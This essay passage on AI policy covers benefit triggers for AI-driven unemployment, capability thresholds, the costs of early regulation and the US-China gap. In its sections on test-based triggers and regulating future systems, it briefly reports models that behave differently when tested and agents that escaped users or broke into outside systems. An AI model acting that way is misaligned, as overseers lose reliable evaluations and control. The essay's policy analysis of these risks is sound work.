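The system has large gaps, though. Regular benefits depend on past wages, so graduates who never found a first job usually get nothing, and most freelancers get nothing either. This matters because some of the early evidence of harm from AI, which Gimbel disputes, concerns young people in entry-level work. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* adds that benefit claims in 2026 did not rise along with unemployment. If so, California's dashboard could miss some job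 losses, because it relies on unemployment insurance data, according to Hoodline (2026). Wyden's bill would cover part of the gap in benefits with a separate jobseeker allowance.

### A trigger that has existed since 1970

Regular unemployment benefits last 26 weeks in most states. The federal-state Extended Benefits program adds 13 or 20 weeks when a state's unemployment passes certain thresholds, but the extra weeks rarely arrive in time.

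Part of the problem is that the compulsory trigger uses the insured unemployment rate, which counts only people drawing regular benefits. Anyone who has used up 26 weeks drops out of the count, so the rate can fall because people have run out of benefits. The rate must also be at least 20% higher than in the same period of the previous two years, so the program can switch off during a long slump even if unemployment stays high. States may add an easier trigger, at 6.5% total unemployment, but many have not, partly because they normally pay half the cost.

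Even that trigger is slow. The national unemployment rate didn't reach 6.5% until October 2008, ten months into the Great Recession (Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber, 2022, *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration*). Congress has passed temporary benefit extensions in every recession of the past 40 years.

To test whether a better automatic trigger would have outperformed Congress, the three economists simulated individual work histories in each state and compared 18 automatic designs with what Congress did between 2001 and 2015. The designs varied in how many steps they had, whether people kept their remaining weeks when the trigger switched off, and whether they included an early trigger like the half-point one in Wyden's bill. Economists call that trigger the Sahm rule, after Claudia Sahm.

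Congress's improvised extensions of unemployment benefits covered about as much long-term unemployment as the more generous automatic designs, and a larger share of their help came in months when jobs were scarce. Adding the Sahm rule made the targeting worse in every design, because the rule can trigger while unemployment is still very low. State-level versions of the rule also gave many false alarms, after which a state's unemployment stayed flat or fell. The national version gave no such false alarms, and in about half of cases a state's unemployment rate rose by at least one percentage point after it triggered.

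This weakens the claim that legislators always act too late, but it doesn't show that improvising is the better system. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues note that emergency benefits lapsed seven times between 2002 and 2012 and again at the start of 2021. In January 2014, unemployed people went from up to 67 additional weeks of benefits to none. Jonathan Gruber says in MIT Economics' *Economists weigh a new approach to unemployment insurance* that this kind of last-minute uncertainty "is costly to people".

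Automatic triggers would add almost nothing to what Congress ends up spending anyway. But the Congressional Budget Office compares a bill with current law, which doesn't include future emergency extensions, so it counts the triggers as new spending.

The study's main limitation for AI is that it covers two recessions in which Congress wanted to act. Anthropic's worst scenario combines record unemployment with record output. Legislators watching a booming stock market might feel much less urgency than they did in 2008, so their past behavior might be a poor guide.

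Legislators can also tie aid to a measure that turns it off at the wrong time. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Wealth, Family Credits, And Billionaire Taxes* describes a Colorado tax credit for families that takes effect only if state revenue grows by at least 3% a year. Experts credit it with cutting child poverty in the state by 37% in 2025, the only year it has paid out. Revenue is forecast to grow by 1.8% and 2.8% in the next two years, so the credit may stay off in both. The trigger protects the state budget, but families are likely to need the money most when the economy is weak.

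### When the computers failed in 2020

A well-timed trigger doesn't help if the state can't pay people. In March 2020, new unemployment claims jumped from 211,000 a week to 6.6 million; the previous record was 695,000. *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (Evermore, 2026), written for the National Employment Law Project, a workers' advocacy group, reports that nearly every state's computer system crashed under the claims and the three new programs that Congress had added. By May, organized criminals were filing fake claims, and some states temporarily stopped all payments while they worked out how to block the fake ones.

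Many of the later problems were administrative. Several states asked people only once whether COVID-19 was the reason they were out of work. In the autumn, federal officials told those states they needed a reason for every week, so the states had to write to everyone again, and people who missed the letter could end up with a debt for money they had been entitled to. A top-up program that President Trump announced in August ran out of money on September 5, before half the states had it working. In December, Trump signed an extension just before the deadline, but payments still paused while states reprogrammed their systems.

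Evermore nonetheless counts the programs as a great success because they paid $850 billion to 53 million people, and that seems fair. But Congress halved the funding for repairs to the state systems in 2023, and the Trump administration later took back money that had already reached the states. Anyone writing a dormant law on job loss should probably begin with these systems, and should require states to rehearse a sudden tenfold rise in claims. The new benefit should also be simple enough for the least capable state system to calculate.

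### Which triggers would have fired in November 2026

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 and employers cut 6,000 jobs overall, HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* gives a Goldman Sachs count of 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. If every proposal above had been law, this is what would have happened:

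| Proposal | Trigger | Fired? |
|---|---|---|
| Wyden, level | 5.5% national average over three months | No |
| Wyden, rise | Half a point above the lowest average in 12 months | Almost certainly not |
| Schatz | Above 5.5% for two quarters | No |
| Extended Benefits, optional trigger | 6.5% in a state | Not at the national rate |
| Casar | Higher tax rates above 5.0%, on a slightly broader measure | No, base rates only |
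| Anthropic, Tier 2 | About 10% | No |
| Anthropic, Tier 3 | Above historical peaks | No |
| Bores | Participation, wages or productivity | Nobody can say without numbers |
| OpenAI | Not yet defined | Nobody can say |

Wyden's half-point trigger would have fired only if the three-month average unemployment rate had been around 3.5% at some time in the previous year, which would be close to the lowest in half a century. His state trigger might have fired in a few places. In the summer of 2025, for example, California's unemployment rate was about 5.5%, while the national rate was a little over 4%.

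Given these figures, it was probably right that almost no triggers fired. The 208,000 layoffs were spread over 42 months, or about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers normally lay off more than 1.5 million people a month. The total roughly equals one ordinary week of new unemployment claims. The US labor force is about 170 million people, so even if none of the 208,000 had found another job, they would have added only 0.12 percentage points to the unemployment rate.

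The same arithmetic shows that a national unemployment rate can hide severe job losses in one occupation. If an occupation with one million workers lost 30% of its jobs in a year and none of the 300,000 people affected found other work, unemployment in that group of one million would be worse than in the Great Depression, but the national rate would rise by only 0.18 points, from 4.0% to about 4.2%. Reaching 5.5% would take about 2.5 million more unemployed people, or more than eight such collapses at once. If a third of the 300,000 took worse jobs and another third gave up looking, neither group would count as unemployed, and the national rate would rise by about 0.06 points, which might not change the published figure.

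Job gains in some fields also hide losses in others. Goldman thinks AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of tech. It also estimates that data centers have put construction employment 319,000 jobs above trend, but few workers laid off from those other fields will move into construction.

A law could instead set a separate trigger for each occupation. This would partly answer Gimbel's objection, since legislators could use data to identify which jobs were at risk instead of guessing. But the official unemployment rate comes from a survey of about 60,000 households, so estimates for a single occupation would be even noisier than state estimates, which Chodorow-Reich and colleagues found noisy enough to cause false alarms.

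Counting layoffs that employers blame on AI has a different weakness. The Office of Sen. Warner (2025) described a bipartisan bill that would require large companies to report such layoffs every quarter. GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. A company may blame AI now because that sounds better to investors than weak sales, but if the reports triggered a tax, it would have a reason to deny that AI was involved. AI might also do some of its damage by reducing hiring, which layoff reports would miss. The reports could be useful as a warning, but they would make a bad legal trigger.

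### The worry about idle workers

Critics of new safety nets say that people will look less hard for work if the government pays them while they are unemployed. They made this argument most loudly during the pandemic. Congress let the CARES Act's $600 weekly supplement expire in July 2020 after many people blamed it for keeping workers at home, and in 2021 Montana was the first of many Republican-led states to end pandemic benefits early. The critics had a point about the design, because the flat sum left many low-paid people with more than they had earned before. Congress chose a flat sum partly because many state computer systems could not calculate a share of each worker's old wage, so better systems would have prevented much of the dispute.

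Anthropic replies that extended unemployment benefits in the Great Recession and the pandemic did little to discourage people from looking for work, and helped families keep up essential spending. It cites two studies by researchers including Chodorow-Reich and Ganong. Both concern temporary help during severe downturns. They are good evidence for extensions that take effect when jobs are scarce, because if one person stops looking then, someone else will usually fill the vacancy. They provide much less evidence about a permanent dividend, or about an early trigger that starts payments while employers are still hiring.

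Some proposals avoid the objection by paying for work. Wage insurance goes only to people who have taken a new job at lower pay. It did well in a US study, but Anthropic acknowledges less encouraging results from Canada and Germany. Casar's bill would spend the AI tax on jobs in housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) quotes Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University as saying that "the most direct policy response to mass unemployment is mass employment". The jobs would take time to create, since agencies would have to run a grant competition and the winners would have to hire people, so workers would still need benefits in the meantime. Evermore would rather rebuild the public Employment Service, which helps people find existing jobs.

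If AI permanently reduced the demand for human work, the worry about idleness would matter much less. Anthropic warns that policies tying income to employment could then make matters worse. When unemployment starts to rise, nobody will know whether the fall in demand is permanent, which is a good reason for a law to end the response or require a review after a fixed time.

### Triggers based on what a model can do

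A law triggered by rising unemployment takes effect only after the harm has begun. That delay may be tolerable for job loss, which the government can partly make up for with money, but not for a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. For risks like that, the trigger has to be an ability that shows up in testing.

Holden Karnofsky gave the best-known account of this approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in September 2024. Under an if-then commitment, if a model has a certain dangerous capability, its developer must delay release or further development until certain safeguards are in place. In his main example, if a model can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must ensure that ordinary users can't easily get that help. The commitment is attractive because people who expect such a model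 in two years and people who expect it in 20 can agree on it today. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in 2025, so he isn't a neutral observer of such policies.

Companies were already writing trigger-based rules for themselves. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from late 2023, scored each model's risk after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or below, and could continue developing it only if it scored "high" or below.

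Judged as dormant laws, these policies are weakest on who certifies the trigger and on how the policy can be ended. The company runs the tests, interprets the results, and loses money if it finds that the trigger has been met. It can also rewrite the policy. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without similar safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to halt training unilaterally if its safeguards weren't ready. Both companies reasonably argue that stopping alone may achieve little, but that supports putting the trigger in a law that covers all AI companies.

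Current law, including SB 53, mostly relies on the computing power used in training, which is easier to measure than a model's abilities. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as a systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise, and the Commission can add models below that threshold. Developers know roughly how much computing a training run will use before it starts, so there is little to dispute. But computing power is only a proxy for abilities, and as methods improve, smaller runs produce the same abilities. A developer can also stay just under the threshold or build on a model that someone else trained. A sensible law would probably use computing power to decide who must test and the test results to decide what happens next.

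Test results will be open to dispute. If testers fail to get a model to do something dangerous, it may be unable to, or they may not have tried hard enough, and some models behave differently when they are being tested. The rule for doubtful cases therefore matters as much as the threshold. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 when it released the model in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model crossed its threshold for help with weapons, though it had not established that it did. If someone else has to prove that a model is dangerous, the developer has a reason not to look for danger, so a trigger that takes effect unless the developer shows the model is safe gives it more reason to test thoroughly.

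A threshold can also be set so high that no model will ever meet it. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that OpenAI's original danger levels "feel high". To reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity, a model had to be able to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity, across all software projects, without human help. Under a literal reading of that definition, a model that could break into 95% of the world's software would have fallen short, and OpenAI could have continued developing it. Claude Mythos, which alarmed the White House in 2026, would probably not have reached the level either.

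Legislators can check for this before they vote. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues tested their triggers against past recessions to see when each would have fired, and a committee could do the same with past models and incidents. If neither Mythos nor the agents that broke into Hugging Face would have met the proposed threshold, its supporters should have to explain what kind of event would. The right threshold also depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. A few unnecessary weeks of unemployment benefits cost little, because few people claim them when jobs are plentiful, so that trigger can be sensitive. Mistakenly ordering the withdrawal of a model that thousands of hospitals use would do much more damage. A law could set a high threshold for that order and a much lower one for less disruptive steps, such as outside testing or a short delay before release.

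## What rules made too early cost

A bad law can keep a useful product from ever existing. A company that pays a fine will complain, but patients will never know they missed a helpful AI tool that was never launched. Critics of early regulation think legislators ignore such losses because no one sees them.

### The case for leaving inventors alone

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is the best-known defender of permissionless innovation, the principle that people should be free to try new technologies and that governments should step in only when someone has shown serious harm. He testified to Congress in 2025 that European policy treats entrepreneurs as "guilty until proven innocent" of some theoretical future crime, and that this devastated Europe's digital economy. He has asked Congress for a "learning period", a moratorium on new AI mandates.

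Thierer credits America's lead in computing to the light-touch policy of the 1990s. The United States also had a huge single market, plenty of venture capital and decades of military research funding, so policy probably explains only part of the lead. Some of the light-touch policy was early legislation, such as the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, so his history is a better argument against restrictive early laws than against early laws in general.

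*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) goes further and defends doing less as a general rule. Dickinson describes a cycle of wonder, fear and legislation that has followed new technologies since the printing press, which the Catholic Church first welcomed as a "divine art". He would mostly leave AI to the general law on fraud, negligence, contracts and crime, which judges can extend case by case. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, which relied on general law, gives him some support. But courts mostly act after the damage is done, and no court could compensate the victims of a pandemic.

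The libertarian Cato Institute is less opposed to new law than either of them. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) thinks a federal AI law could help both consumers and industry, provided it replaces the patchwork of state laws. After the midterms, Londono (2026) noted in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that many members of Congress want heavy regulation but that any bill has to survive a veto. He sees this as a chance for a light-touch law that deals with the main concerns.

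These critics describe several ways for an early rule to do damage:

- Compliance has fixed costs, which large firms can absorb and small ones often can't. Dickinson's example is a Mississippi law that makes social media platforms verify users' ages. Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it didn't have the means to comply. Large firms can also afford more lobbyists while legislators are writing the rules.
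- Legislators may guess wrong about the danger. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots* borrows the phrase "Ready! Fire! Aim!" from a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency, for rules that arrive before anyone has shown that a problem exists.
- Rules are hard to change. American agencies have to go through so many steps to revise a regulation that they often leave an outdated one in place, which lawyers call ossification. Companies that have already paid to comply may not want it changed either.
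- Some products never appear, and nobody counts them.

### Apps that disappeared after Europe's privacy law

Economists have tried to count the products withdrawn or never launched after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number available fell from 2.8 million at the end of 2017 to about 1.9 million a year later. The researchers attribute the loss of about a third of all apps to the law, and find that launches of new apps fell by 47%. Of the 650 German developers they surveyed, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app.

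The apps that left had few users, so their exit probably did little harm. The loss of new apps matters more. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total number of new apps, so the law seems to have prevented successes along with failures, as would happen if developers couldn't tell beforehand which apps would succeed. Using a model built from these figures, Janßen and colleagues estimated that the long-run loss to consumers was 32% of the benefit they got from apps.

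The figures are uncertain, partly because the GDPR covers anyone who handles Europeans' data, wherever the company is based, which left hardly any unaffected apps for comparison. New apps also became rarer in Apple's store, which suggests that Google's own policies didn't cause the decline. But Apple was cracking down on template-built apps at around the same time, so the decline in its store may have had a different cause. The 32% is a model estimate that leaves out most of the value of better privacy.

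Other research has mostly found similar results. Johnson (2022), in *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*, reviewed studies of the GDPR and found that most of them documented harm to firms, along with some real improvements in privacy. Gilman and Wagman (2024) add that researchers have studied the benefits of privacy rules far less than the costs. This is partly because a drop in the number of apps shows up in the statistics, but nobody can count the data leaks that a rule prevented. Critics of regulation rarely mention this limitation.

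The study is a fairly good guide to rules on everyday uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, because small companies build many of these products and would face the same kind of paperwork. It's a poor guide to rules on frontier AI, because having to publish a safety plan won't deter a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run.

### French companies that avoid a 50th employee

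In France, a company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and meet several other duties. Many companies stay just below that size. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen (2023) used this threshold to measure how these duties affect innovation, which they track through patents.

Aghion and colleagues looked at what happens when demand suddenly grows in a company's export markets. Companies normally respond by innovating more, but those just below 50 employees responded much less, presumably because growing would have made them subject to the duties that begin at 50. The researchers estimate that these duties act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%. That would lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%, leaving the economy about 2% smaller after 20 years.

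The harm was confined to incremental patents. Radical innovation didn't suffer, probably because a company that decides to cross the threshold tries to grow well past it. This is mildly reassuring about frontier AI, where companies are trying to build something far more capable than the last model. But AI laws also have many thresholds, and a company with $490 million in revenue might hesitate to grow if SB 53's fullest duties start at $500 million. The study also found that the duties pushed innovation toward labor-saving technology, so trying to protect jobs from AI by making employees more expensive could backfire.

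Both studies show that rules can reduce innovation, which few people doubt, but neither measures the harm from regulating early. The GDPR replaced a European privacy directive from 1995, and French labor law regulates companies that have existed for generations. To show that early rules do more damage than late ones, researchers would have to compare the two, which neither study does.

### Nuclear power and home taping

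Nuclear power is probably the most popular historical example of overregulation. American construction costs rose steeply from the 1970s, and utilities canceled more than 100 reactors. Safety rules contributed, especially when they changed during construction and builders had to redo finished work. But in a 2020 *Joule* paper, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues traced over half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising workers. Some of that supervision was itself a response to regulation, so it is hard to separate the effect of the rules from other causes. Electricity demand was also growing more slowly than utilities had expected, and high interest rates made borrowing expensive.

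The timing of American nuclear regulation doesn't fit the argument against early rules very well. Congress put private reactors under federal licensing in 1954, before there was a commercial industry, and utilities still ordered reactors in large numbers in the late 1960s. The most expensive rule changes came after that. This history is better evidence against frequent rule changes than against early rules, though a government that regulates a technology it doesn't understand will probably have to change the rules often.

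The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 is a clearer case of a rule with the wrong target. Record companies feared digital tape because it made perfect copies, and the threat of lawsuits had kept digital recorders out of most American homes. The act required recorders to block copies of copies, and it put a royalty of 2% on the machines and 3% on blank media. In exchange, it protected manufacturers and home users from copyright suits. Then people started copying music with computers instead. In 1999, a federal appeals court ruled that the act didn't cover the Rio, an early MP3 player, because the Rio copied its music from a computer's hard drive.

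Digital tape was expensive and had lost several years to legal threats before Congress passed the act, which critics sometimes blame for the format's failure. The act probably did little harm because its definitions were so narrow. An agency with the power to update them, as Winter and Bullock recommend for AI, might have extended the royalty and the copying limits to MP3 players. Flexible definitions keep a law relevant, which helps only if the law was a good idea. Congress never repealed the act, and a group that collects the royalties was still fighting carmakers over dashboard hard drives that copy CDs when an appeals court ruled against it in 2020.

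### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the best available test of early AI regulation, because the European Commission published its draft in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the draft classified uses of AI as unacceptable, high or limited risk. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, was high-risk.

A general-purpose model doesn't fit this scheme, since one model can rank applicants, write poems and look for security flaws. The Parliament and the national governments therefore added a separate chapter on such models before the law was published in July 2024. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the law for the first time.

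| Duty | In the 2021 draft? | Start date in the 2024 law | Start date now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on unacceptable uses | Yes | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | No separate chapter | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | Yes | August 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | Yes | August 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
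| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of children or of people who haven't consented | No | None | December 2, 2026 |

The EU postponed the high-risk duties, which it had been working on since 2021, but kept to its schedule for general-purpose models. If early rules fail because lawmakers don't understand new technology, the rules for general-purpose models should have been the ones delayed, because that technology is newer.

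The high-risk duties had a different problem, because the standards they depend on were late. The law describes these duties in general terms and relies on technical standards for the details. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the standards. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard came out only in October 2026. For general-purpose models, the Commission instead relied on a voluntary code of practice, which was ready but gives companies less legal certainty.

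Making the rules too early may still explain part of the delay. It's hard to standardize a test for bias in hiring software when specialists disagree about how to measure bias. But standards bodies often miss deadlines on much simpler subjects too.

The Commission first proposed something like a trigger. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the duties would have started six or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, with a final date in case it never did. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that the Parliament preferred fixed dates, to end the uncertainty about when the rules would apply. That uncertainty is a drawback of laws that wait for a trigger, since companies can't easily plan for a duty that might start next spring or in three years. But with fixed dates, the EU will face the same choice again if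 the remaining standards aren't ready by December 2027.

The high-risk duties have never applied, so there are only forecasts of their effect on innovation, and these differ widely. In 2021, the Commission estimated that bringing an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, into compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the law, put the cost for a small company at up to €400,000. Much of the gap comes from whether a company must build a quality management system from scratch. Some companies have kept products out of Europe, as Meta did with its multimodal models in 2024, but that dispute was largely about privacy law.

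The postponement probably also did some harm. It took effect on July 27, 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), only six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money they could have kept for another year, which left them worse off than companies that had gambled on a delay. As a result, more companies will probably gamble next time.

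Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the law demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". CFG, a Brussels think tank that wants strong AI governance, has doubts too. In *The closing window for AI governance*, it warned that the law risked being premature and would be difficult to amend. The EU did amend it two years after publication, but moving a date is easier than rewriting the definition of a high-risk system.

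### Colorado's three versions

Colorado passed a similar law in May 2024. It would have required developers and users of AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and health care to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and urged legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

Colorado legislators tried to revise the state's AI law in a special session in August 2025, but they couldn't agree on how developers and users should share liability, so they only postponed its start to June 30, 2026. In May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law, which starts in January 2027 and mainly requires companies to tell people when AI has influenced an important decision about them. The original law never applied to anyone, so it provides no evidence about how such rules affect innovation or discrimination.

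Colorado's law has performed the worst of the AI laws considered here. The state enacted it with known defects, hoping to fix them before the deadline, but the deadline gave every interest group a reason to hold out for a better deal. The law also became an easy target, and it was the only one President Trump criticized by name in his December 2025 order against state AI laws. But Colorado's dispute was mostly over who should pay when an existing kind of software discriminates, and waiting for more capable AI wouldn't have settled that.

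### Regulating systems that don't exist yet

At the end of 2024, just after SB 1047 failed, Anton Leicht raised a more political objection in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*. Leicht (2024) argued that a law against future risks creates paperwork and discourages investment at once, while its benefits come later and may never be visible. Such a law makes almost nobody's life better in the short run, so it's likely to be unpopular.

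Advocates also have to describe a danger vividly to justify strict rules. Leicht thinks early briefings on AI-designed pathogens alarmed some officials more than the evidence justified, and that those officials trusted the advocates less once better evidence arrived. He also thinks the fight over SB 1047 left an organized opposition that mostly ignored the bill's concessions and could reassemble immediately. The industry's political spending since 2025 suggests he was right about the opposition. He would have used the period to build government testing institutes, which attracted far less hostility.

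In December 2024, he wrote that models that could assist large cyberattacks and agents that could escape their users didn't yet exist. That was out of date within 20 months, after Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies then disclosed further cases of agents breaching outside systems, including government websites, and that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

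SB 1047's audit and shutdown requirements look like reasonable precautions against escaping agents, a risk the bill roughly anticipated before it existed. Leicht says his argument is weaker if dangers arrive in sudden jumps. Institutions aren't a safe alternative either, given the decline of the American testing center. But his point about the political downsides still stands.

### Waiting, and legislating in a panic

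Defenders of early rules reply that waiting has drawbacks too, one being that someone else will improvise rules. Lau and colleagues report that while Congress did nothing in the autumn of 2026, Florida tried to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. That would be harsher than most of the bills in Congress, and it would bind only one company. Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* that Congress, rather than the states, must act decisively now because AI is central to national security. They largely agree with Cato about who should write the rules.

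Another reply is that legislators who wait for a disaster will write worse rules in a panic. In late 2010, for example, Germany's government extended the lives of the country's nuclear reactors. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, it shut the oldest ones within days, and that summer parliament voted to close the rest by 2022. Coal replaced much of the lost electricity. An early version of a study by Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the resulting air pollution killed about 1,100 additional people a year.

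But Germany's 2011 decision largely revived a gradual nuclear phase-out that a 2002 law had already set. Having a policy ready didn't protect Germany from a hasty decision, because the accident changed how people felt about nuclear power without much changing the safety of German reactors. Fear of panicked legislation is a good reason to debate a proposal thoroughly in calm conditions, including whether to pass it at all, but a weaker reason to pass it now.

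Londono shares the worry about panic but draws the opposite lesson. In the Washington Examiner, he warned that an administration that answers every advance in AI with heavier regulation doesn't have much of a policy, and will need still harsher rules when stronger models arrive. A law with thresholds set in advance would avoid the improvising he objects to, though he doesn't want the heavier rules either.

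Defenders also say that revising a law can show that the system works. The EU's amendments loosened some duties, especially for smaller organizations, but also added bans on sexual deepfakes, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. The new bans look like real learning, because the apps that make such images had become a visible problem. The postponements are harder to defend this way. Legislators learned that the standards were late, but not whether the postponed duties protect people, since nobody has had to follow them.

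### Expiry dates and review clauses

The usual remedy for lock-in is to make a law temporary or to schedule a review. If the legislature is deadlocked, a temporary law expires, while a law with a scheduled review stays in force.

In 1976, Colorado became the first state to adopt a general "sunset" law, under which agencies expired unless legislators renewed them. About 35 states copied it within a few years, but roughly a dozen later dropped or suspended theirs, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few important agencies. Legislators may also simply renew a temporary law, as they did with the Patriot Act.

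Laws can also expire by accident. A 2015 federal law protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks. Despite support from both parties, it lapsed at the end of September 2025 because Congress was fighting over the budget. It returned only when the government shutdown ended in November. An AI incident reporting law could easily lapse the same way, perhaps when it was most needed.

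So the choice between an expiry date and a review clause should depend on which mistake would be worse. An expiry date suits a rule that burdens many small companies and has uncertain benefits, such as a documentation duty for hiring software. A review clause is safer for a rule that covers five companies and might prevent a catastrophe. SB 53 takes this approach by requiring a state department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027. The AI Act also has regular reviews and lets the Commission change the list of high-risk uses without new legislation. Reviews are easy to ignore, but a legislature could require a vote on the reviewer's recommendations.

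### Which kinds of early action the evidence covers

All the measured harms come from binding law, the fourth grade of early action. No study here found that a published proposal or a draft bill reduced innovation. Proposals and drafts have the political drawbacks that Leicht describes, lost credibility and organized opposition, and he thinks building institutions has hardly any.

The effects of laws that don't bind yet are harder to judge. The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016, two years before it applied, and Janßen and colleagues found that launches of new apps were already falling before it took effect. Developers won't start a product they expect the law to make unprofitable. An AI law that applies only once a trigger is met could discourage investment in the same way, even if that never happens. The effect should be smaller when the trigger is unlikely, and smaller still when it concerns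 something like mass unemployment, which no single developer controls.

The AI Act's delays suggest that governments should build regulatory capacity before they set a deadline. If the EU had waited for the standards before fixing a start date, companies would have known what to prepare for. But without a deadline, the standards bodies might have taken even longer.

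## Whether early rules cede ground to less democratic states

A rule can be worth its price at home and still be a mistake if a foreign rival gains from it. People who oppose early AI rules for this reason rely on four premises:

1. The rule slows the development of frontier AI at home.
2. Rivals don't slow down.
3. The lost lead matters.
4. Less democratic states would use what they gain to do harm.

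The US government has made this argument many times. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". That July, the White House described "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI in America's AI Action Plan. President Trump wrote in his December order against state AI laws that American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", and in the autumn of 2026 he was still saying that the United States was ahead of China and did not need a deal.

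Companies also use this argument. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers can train on any data while American developers lose the fair use exception to copyright. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic cited collective action problems when it dropped its promise to pause development in February 2026.

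By September 2026, several company heads had changed their emphasis. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, recount that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support for Dario Amodei's call to slow frontier AI development. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to build the tools for slowing it.

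### How big the American lead is

Epoch AI, a research group, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In the spring of 2026, CAISI, the US government's testing center, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. The Decoder reported that DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly level with much newer American ones. The US government has a stake in CAISI's finding, and British government testers found a somewhat smaller gap. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

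In July, the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios wrote in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) that it had "all but erased" the American lead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce. But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought K3 was at least four months behind and probably six.

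Government testers found in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models at hacking. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. When tested on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of takeover, while the best American models did so on an average of 20.

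In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap between US and Chinese models at about 3%, the lowest on record. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it might reach nine months. Both could be right, because scores on many tests cluster near the top, where a few percentage points can represent many months of work. All these figures also compare released models, and companies in either country may have better unreleased ones. Four to nine months is a fair reading of the overall gap, which is smaller in coding and larger in hacking.

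### What the lead depends on

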